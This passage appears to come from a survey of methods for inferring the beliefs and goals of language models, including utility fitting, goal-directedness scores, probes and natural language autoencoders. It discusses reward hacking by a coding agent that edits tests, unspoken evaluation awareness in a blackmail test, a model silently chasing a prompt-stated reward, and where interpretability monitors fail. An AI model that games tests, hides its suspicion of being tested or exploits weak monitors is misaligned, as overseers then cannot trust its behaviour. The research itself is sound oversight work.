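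Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits must be able to generate the person's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs come very close to this limit. One combines a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does. A realistic pair has to contain much more, such as how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs, and it can't separate a realistic pair from its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what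 counts as rational.

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization are assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few such assumptions might be enough if there is plenty of data, so they see no reason to despair over the result. Some researchers have tried to infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, at the same time as preferences. Others hope to explain biases as the best use of limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this, partly because it assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

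The theorem is about an observer who sees only the policy, but researchers can also look inside a language model. A stored rule to edit failing tests and a process that compares possible results could produce the same edits, but researchers may be able to tell them apart by their mechanisms. They would still need some assumption about which part of the mechanism counts as the goal. The functional definition of a goal supplies one by counting only outcomes that a system selects actions to bring about, which rules out the agent that wants the tests to fail.

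### Estimating beliefs and goals together

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured models' beliefs separately and then used them to infer goals. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In one conversation the model stated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. In another it chose to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected costs of these choices are

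$$L(\text{ill}) = c_{FP}(1 - p), \qquad L(\text{not ill}) = c_{FN}\, p, \qquad L(\text{defer}) = c_{\text{defer}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness, and $c_{\text{defer}}$ the cost of deferring. The researchers looked for the costs that best explained each model's choices, assuming that it usually preferred lower expected costs.

This inference requires the stated probabilities. A model that diagnoses an illness instead of ruling it out when $p = 0.2$ acts as if missing an illness ($c_{FN}$) is more than four times as bad as a false alarm ($c_{FP}$), since $0.2\,c_{FN}$ must exceed $0.8\,c_{FP}$. The same diagnosis when $p = 0.6$ shows only that the model acts as if missing an illness is more than two thirds as bad as a false alarm.

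The best-fitting costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs the models gave when asked matched only 24% to 60%. Part of the better fit was easy to achieve, because some models deferred nearly every time in some settings, and a very low cost of deferral fits that behaviour whatever the model believes.

The researchers then tried to change the models' costs and beliefs separately. When they told a model the costs, its decisions improved most in the cases where their analysis predicted the largest gains (a correlation of 0.56). When they told it the correct probability, they predicted its decisions from the new belief and the old costs, but these predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. The models had also become less willing to defer, as if the explicit probability had changed their goals. After the researchers re-estimated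 the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

This weakens the test of the coding agent. A message about what the user wants might raise the agent's estimate of how likely the user is to object, but it might also increase the weight the agent gives to the user's wishes. If the agent then switched to fixing the program, a supervisor couldn't be sure that satisfying the user had been its goal all along.

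### Utilities fitted to choices

Researchers can sidestep some of these questions by asking a model to compare outcomes directly, so that it doesn't have to predict what its actions would lead to. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". For each pair the model said which state of the world it would prefer. The researchers assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they measured the gap between the two means in standard deviations:

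$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should pick $x$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this picture better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations. The labels for these probes come from the model's own answers to questions about which outcome it prefers, so the probes' success doesn't show that the utilities affect anything the model does beyond answering such questions.

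Some of the fitted utilities suggested that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models. Researchers later reproduced much of the coherence but questioned what it means.

The utilities may not hold outside the questionnaire. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no stated task. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. A high correlation is easy to get when the list includes outcomes as different as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly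 between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

These shifts could mean that the model has different goals in different contexts, or that it has the same goals but different beliefs about what each audience expects. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a ratio measured in one context is a poor predictor of what the model will do in another.

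Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a model has a single set of preferences even within one context. They asked seven open models to make pairwise choices on four subjects, including whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Noise around a single ranking could not explain cycles this strong, and the inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options the same.

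Several consistent rankings can produce a cycle when combined. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings, each a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had nearly five rankings, while one was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices.

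These rankings don't necessarily reflect competing values. It took more than four rankings to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which isotope has the longer half-life. That question has a correct answer, so the extra rankings probably reflect confused beliefs or different ways of guessing. The models in this study were fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles were rarest in the largest models, so both papers may be right about the models they tested.

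It is harder to tell whether the fitted utilities motivate the model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which that model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see this part of the prompt preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better work, since adding an explicit appeal for effort to a prompt produced work that won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the same prompt without the appeal.

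The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't seem to ignore its promises altogether. When it promised to fund something harmful, their work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no promised outcome. However, safety training could have taught them to respond badly to harmful text whether or not they believed it. An outcome that a model ranks highly but does nothing extra to bring about is a weak candidate for a goal in the functional sense. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence from freer choices. When they asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer just over 60% of the time, though they were only saying what they would choose.

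### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

A different approach starts with a possible goal and measures how well that goal predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on Dennett's intentional stance. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time.

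To score a goal, they imagine an agent that pursues it with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this agent takes action $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $U$ is the utility function for the goal and $\beta$ sets the competence. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of this agent gives to the real system's actions, minus the same average for random guessing. The best model of the mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time and averages −0.50. Guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

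Suppose a coding agent always edits the test, even in the half of its tasks where it knows the user would object. With the chances in the first table, the goal of passing the tests scores the full 0.69, and the goal of satisfying the user scores only 0.17. The 0.17 comes from a negative $\beta$, which models the agent as trying to *dissatisfy* the user, because the measure gives equal credit for pursuing a goal and for working against it. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than random. If the agent had never had a user who would object, both goals would score 0.69.

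Researchers don't always know which goal to test, so MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure to families of utility functions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose checking whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations. They tested this in toy environments.

An agent can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities to pursue a goal it is given. On tasks that required models to combine several capabilities, most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI performed worse than their capabilities allowed. Because researchers choose the goals, this method can't reveal a goal that they haven't thought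 of.

### Ends, means and habits

Even if the coding agent is clearly trying to make the tests pass, a supervisor would want to know why. Passing the tests could be a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it expects this to lead to something else. Or the agent might have a habit of editing failing tests, whatever the result. To help separate these cases, the supervisor could see how the agent behaves after it learns that the user would object, or after it learns that a copy of the test it can't edit will decide the result.

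| Explanation of the edit | The user would object | A protected copy decides |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests is a final goal | Keeps editing | Fixes the program |
| Passing the tests is a means to satisfying the user | Fixes the program | Fixes the program |
| Editing failing tests is a habit | Keeps editing | Keeps editing |

Mazeika and colleagues looked for instrumental values in the utilities they had fitted to language models. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states. One starting state might have a 70% chance of ending well and the other a 20% chance. If a model values the good ending at 1 and the bad one at 0, and cares about the starting states only as means, it should value those states at 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted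 unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that it depended on the models' beliefs about how likely each starting state was to lead to each ending. This is decent evidence that models can rank means by their ends when asked, but it doesn't show that they pursue those means or ends.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the distinction on an agent that ran on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent read a text version of a small maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

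The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. They think this is more likely than that the agent wanted keys, although an observer who saw only these runs might conclude that it did. The agent might also have mistakenly believed that the key would be useful, since its instructions explained what keys and doors were. We would have to know that the agent believed the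 key was useless before we could call the detour a habit.

### Judging an agent by its own map

To find out what the agent believed about the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to read from its activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, while a linear one did much worse. The resulting maps usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls.

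The researchers used these maps to check whether the agent's bad moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Many of the errors can therefore be explained by false beliefs instead of a lack of interest in the goal, a distinction the researchers couldn't have made from behaviour alone.

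The evidence is suggestive at best. The agent has only four possible moves, and more than one can be optimal, so some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves also matched the real maze better than the decoded one. The decoded maps did better than the real maze when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

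A second decoder tested for plans by predicting the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its guess about one move to work out the next. From activations recorded just before the agent began to reason in writing, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. The decoder did better on the first five moves together with the earlier activations, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. Written reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to decode but the longer route harder.

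To test whether the agent used the information the probes had found, the researchers swapped in activations from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Swapping activations at a single layer had no effect in the part of the prompt where the probes had decoded the map. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers swapped activations at every layer at once, either on the maze itself or just before the agent's answer. Such a broad intervention provides little evidence about which representation controls the moves.

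### From plans to intentions

Other studies of language models' internals have found targets with a clearer causal role. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhyme words in advance, and Arghal and colleagues list several other studies in which models selected later outputs before writing the words in between. Models can also infer a task from examples, such as supplying opposites after seeing a few pairs like "hot, cold" and "tall, short". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. When researchers add this vector to the model's activations in a new prompt without examples, the model often performs the task.

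Iwan Williams asked whether function vectors count as intentions, along with output features, which directly raise or lower the probability of particular words. Friedman and Duede set out the five criteria he used:

- *Directive function*: the state's job is to make the world match its content.
- *Temporal distality*: it can concern results that are some way off.
- *Abstraction*: more than one specific result can satisfy it.
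- *Commitment*: it is fairly stable, fits with other intentions and resists reconsideration.
- *Planning*: it works together with other intentions as part of larger plans.

Williams thinks both kinds of state plausibly meet the first three. They can concern outputs at least ten tokens ahead, for example. Commitment and planning are more doubtful, partly because unused rhyme words still have an influence and partly because one function vector doesn't fully exclude another. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

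More recent evidence makes it less certain that function vectors represent tasks abstractly. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from different kinds of prompt, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. A vector for "give the opposite" may therefore represent something closer to "give the opposite in this format". Opiełka and colleagues also found "concept vectors", which were more stable across formats. These look like better candidates for a model's general idea of a task, but a model can represent a task without intending to do it.

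Friedman and Duede's point about backup plans counts against treating a rejected option's influence as decisive evidence about commitment. Changing the agent's circumstances would be a more informative test. Researchers could let a coding agent start one repair and then show it a slightly better one. A committed agent should usually finish the first repair, but switch if the new one is far better. If the same internal state stayed active while the agent continued with the first repair despite the slightly better option, and suppressing that state made the agent switch, the state would be a good candidate for an intention.

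## Translating activations into sentences

Probes and steering can test for a belief or intention that researchers already suspect, but an overseer would also want to know about states that nobody thought to look for. Since late 2024, several groups have trained language models to read another model's activations and describe them in English. These descriptions can be false even when they are fluent, but they look much more like entries in a log of beliefs and goals than a list of active features does, because a sentence can express a whole proposition and an attitude towards it.

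### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA's input is an activation, and its code is a short English text.

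An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The researchers insert the activation $h$ into this prompt at a point where the vector for an ordinary token would go, and the verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of four or five snippets. The *activation reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, without seeing $h$, and outputs an estimate of the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

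$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $AV(\cdot \mid h)$ is the verbalizer's probability distribution over explanations of $h$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with $z$ as the input and $h$ as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write explanations that lead to accurate estimates.

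Training was unstable when the researchers began with plain copies of the model. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given snippets of text that broke off partway and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. In the main training that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from these summaries.

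The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. An outside test of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, found a similar score of 0.712 on text held back from training.

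### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss doesn't compare the explanation with the truth. The verbalizer could write "a text about football" for every activation from a weather report, and "a text about the weather" for every activation from a football report. Because the reconstructor trains alongside it, the reconstructor could learn to turn "football" back into weather activations, and the loss could be as low as if every description were correct.

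Šekrst and Geld's main objection, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a text can tell the reconstructor which activation to rebuild while giving a wrong account of what that activation represents or does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers' text became garbled while their scores went up.

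The finished NLAs don't seem to rely on such a hidden code. When the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must depend mostly on the words' ordinary meaning. This doesn't rule out the football problem, because the French word for football would work just as well as the English one.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication from the summer of 2026, tested the problem by using Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. For a notice about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

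| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Claude's deliberately false summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

An NLA that almost always wrote falsehoods reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal one. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly even when it made up everything else, and the last word matters a lot for reconstructing the activation at that position. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each honest summary, which describes the last token, still reached 0.67.

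Reinforcement learning removed some errors. In one test, Claude was told to end every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it used up limited space without helping the reconstructor. But the share of the normal NLA's claims that were true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. These numbers come from one small model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used, and larger NLAs make far fewer errors. Still, they show that the training objective doesn't ensure truthful explanations. The Opus 4.6 NLA is more truthful than the Qwen one despite its lower reconstruction score of 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true.

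### Editing an explanation to change what the model does

One way to find out whether an explanation captures something the model uses is to edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that token:

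$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". It may have failed in the other cases because the plan is spread over several tokens, or because the plan matters most at a layer that the NLA doesn't read. Even when the edit worked, the added vector may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse", since the edited text contained that word.

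A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the reward in the prompt, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's explanations included the fact that even numbers were rewarded. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the resulting vector, it gave odd numbers much more often. Random vectors had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it couldn't have promoted them directly. The model seems to have combined the altered information with a tendency to seek reward or avoid penalties.

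Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector might act like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. In that case the altered state could be a belief, a representation of the task's instructions or a disposition towards some outputs, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way. Their objection seems right. The experiment shows that the state guides behaviour, as a belief must, but it doesn't distinguish believing something from accepting it for the purpose of a task. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with Anthropic's public version of the model.

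Both experiments test one part of an explanation at a time. The explanation of the couplet also contained invented details, such as someone asking for help with a poem while wearing a white jacket, and the edit provides no evidence for them.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Developers test a model's behaviour before they release it, but the results are misleading if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. A model has *evaluation awareness* when it represents that it is being tested. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it has an opportunity to blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined, and in one transcript its written reasoning gave no sign that it suspected a test. But the NLA's explanation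 included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

No one can check such a sentence against what the model actually believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the model more or less confident that it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model grade the explanation at each one. If any of the 50 explanations referred to a test, they marked the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

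The researchers first compared 16 standard evaluations, seven of conduct and nine of ability, with conversations with real users and transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding agent. The method flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts (4%), which the researchers took as a rough noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, no transcript contained any written sign of awareness.

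The second manipulation was steering. The researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it worked on six evaluations. Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six, and steering away from it lowered the share. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the verbalizer may have been describing the added vector if the activations it read still contained it.

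For the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, but several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Only the blackmail test had written suspicions in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Fifty tokens is a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and even explanations of tokens right beside a written suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA can therefore easily miss awareness. It also writes about 500 tokens to explain a single activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

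Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that the manipulations show only that *some* state differs between tests and real use. That state might represent how artificial a prompt is, or whether it has the format of a benchmark. The grading strengthens this objection, because an explanation could count as evidence of awareness if it described a task as "consistent with" the format of a named coding benchmark. A programmer can recognise a textbook puzzle without thinking that anyone is testing them. Both of the coding transcripts flagged by the method were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have reflected the conversation's topic rather than a belief about the model's own situation.

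Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use an NLA rather than ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, which would be easier. The question might prompt the model to put together clues it hadn't combined while working, and the model might lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation and has no obvious incentive to protect the model, though the researchers offer both points as speculation. Even a correct report of a suspicion doesn't show whether the suspicion affected the model's behavior. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* describes the same problem for pressure from users, where an NLA can name an influence on an answer without showing whether the answer would have been different without it.

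### Why the share of flagged transcripts is not a credence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that their measure rises and falls with the model's credence, but not that it is calibrated (that its numbers match the size of the credence). If the method flags 20% of transcripts, the model might be almost certain it is being tested in a fifth of the transcripts and unsuspecting in the rest, or it might be mildly suspicious in all of them.

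The percentage also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently has a chance $p$ of mentioning a test, the chance of flagging a transcript is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

With $p = 0.001$, this is about 5%. Sampling 500 tokens instead would have raised it to about 39% without changing what the model believed.

A developer can tell which of two versions of a test is more convincing by comparing the percentage of transcripts flagged for each. But predicting behaviour often requires knowing how high a credence is, not just whether it rose or fell. Suppose a model would cheat only if its credence that it was being tested fell below 0.3. If a more realistic prompt cut the share of flagged transcripts from 20% to 10%, the credence would probably have fallen too, but the developer couldn't tell whether it had fallen below 0.3. To calibrate the measure, researchers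 would need an independent estimate of the credence, perhaps from the model's choices in situations where it had no reason to hide its suspicion.

### Confabulation and how to check for it

NLA explanations often contain *confabulations*, fluent but false statements from a system that is supposed to explain an internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied them by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim in the explanations against the text. In one case, the NLA falsely claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Errors like this, with the right subject but a wrong detail, are typical. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about finer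 details.

Two further patterns help a little in identifying true claims. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so a claim that recurs deserves more trust than one that appears once. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor is partly sensitive to the difference. But the results were noisy, and false claims related to the text also improved the reconstruction. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

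All of these checks concern claims about the input. A reader can look at the passage to see whether it mentions the source, but can't check the claim that a model suspects manipulation this way. The patterns may not carry over to such claims. For example, recurrence is a good filter for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias. The warm-start summaries came from a prompt that asked Claude to imagine what a model was thinking, so the verbalizer may have learned to describe thoughts that language models are supposed to have. This bias could produce the same false claim at every token.

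Despite this gap, Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, presents it as a way of understanding what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read such descriptions will treat an explanation as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. Anthropic's researchers are more careful in practice. They use NLAs to form hypotheses, including in pre-release audits of models, and then test the hypotheses by other methods.

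Math problems offer a rare way to check explanations of a model's thinking. A model that has to answer immediately must do any working internally, and the right working is often predictable. Researchers gave open models easy competition problems that Ryan Greenblatt had collected, and read the NLA's explanation just before each answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. On those 45, 84% of the explanations mentioned Gemma's answer, but only 42% singled it out from other numbers, and only 16% contained anything like a coherent line of reasoning. On the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, the explanation never singled out the answer Gemma was about to give.

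In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up explanations after seeing only the problem, not the activation. The best of ten attempts let the reconstructor rebuild the activation about as well as the real explanation did. So when a real explanation contains plausible working, the verbalizer may have recovered only the problem from the activation and invented the rest, since it is a capable language model and could do some of the sums itself. Perhaps Gemma does little orderly reasoning before it answers, in which case there was not much to report. The NLAs for Claude might do better, but nobody has published the same test on them.

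Some researchers are trying to reduce confabulation by changing how verbalizers are trained. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), for example, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. It also reports that a small verbalizer can describe the activations of larger models better than verbalizers made from those models. If this is correct, a verbalizer doesn't need to be a copy of the model it describes, and describing activations well doesn't require anything like introspection.

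### Asking questions of an activation

*Activation oracles* let the user ask about a particular subject, which an NLA's explanation might not mention. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations and a question as input and reply in English. They used about a million training examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions given to the model that produced the activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it supplied the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

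Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could report things that weren't in the text. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then took activations while a model read only "My name is" and one of the names. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without the oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%. Even the low scores are some evidence that an oracle can read stored knowledge activated by the name. Oracles also did fairly well on models trained to keep a secret.

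Most successes are harder to interpret because of *text inversion*. An oracle is trained extensively to recover nearby words from activations, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that, as anyone reading the transcript could. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) designed tasks on which reconstructing the text wouldn't help. In one, a model worked on a problem that either included all the necessary information or lacked some of it. They selected 54 phrases that could appear in either case, such as "No, because it's a", and gave the oracle the activations from those phrases alone, so the wording couldn't reveal which version the model had seen. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing. When they asked it to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving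 "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked about subjects that Chinese models censor, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations. In the one clear success, the oracle detected that the researchers had steered a model towards talking like a pirate, though the effect was too slight for another language model to find in the text.

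An oracle's accuracy depends on how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rephrasing raised or lowered their scores by up to 10%. In one pair of questions, the first asked why an assistant had given an answer, and the second asked whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The more specific question suggests a plausible reply that the oracle can use to confabulate, and the resulting errors can sound confident. One oracle, asked about a response concerning electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA also makes things up, but no question has suggested the answer to it, so an unprompted mention of ethical concern is somewhat better evidence than an oracle's "yes". Karvonen and colleagues also report frequent wrong guesses, and note that they didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty.

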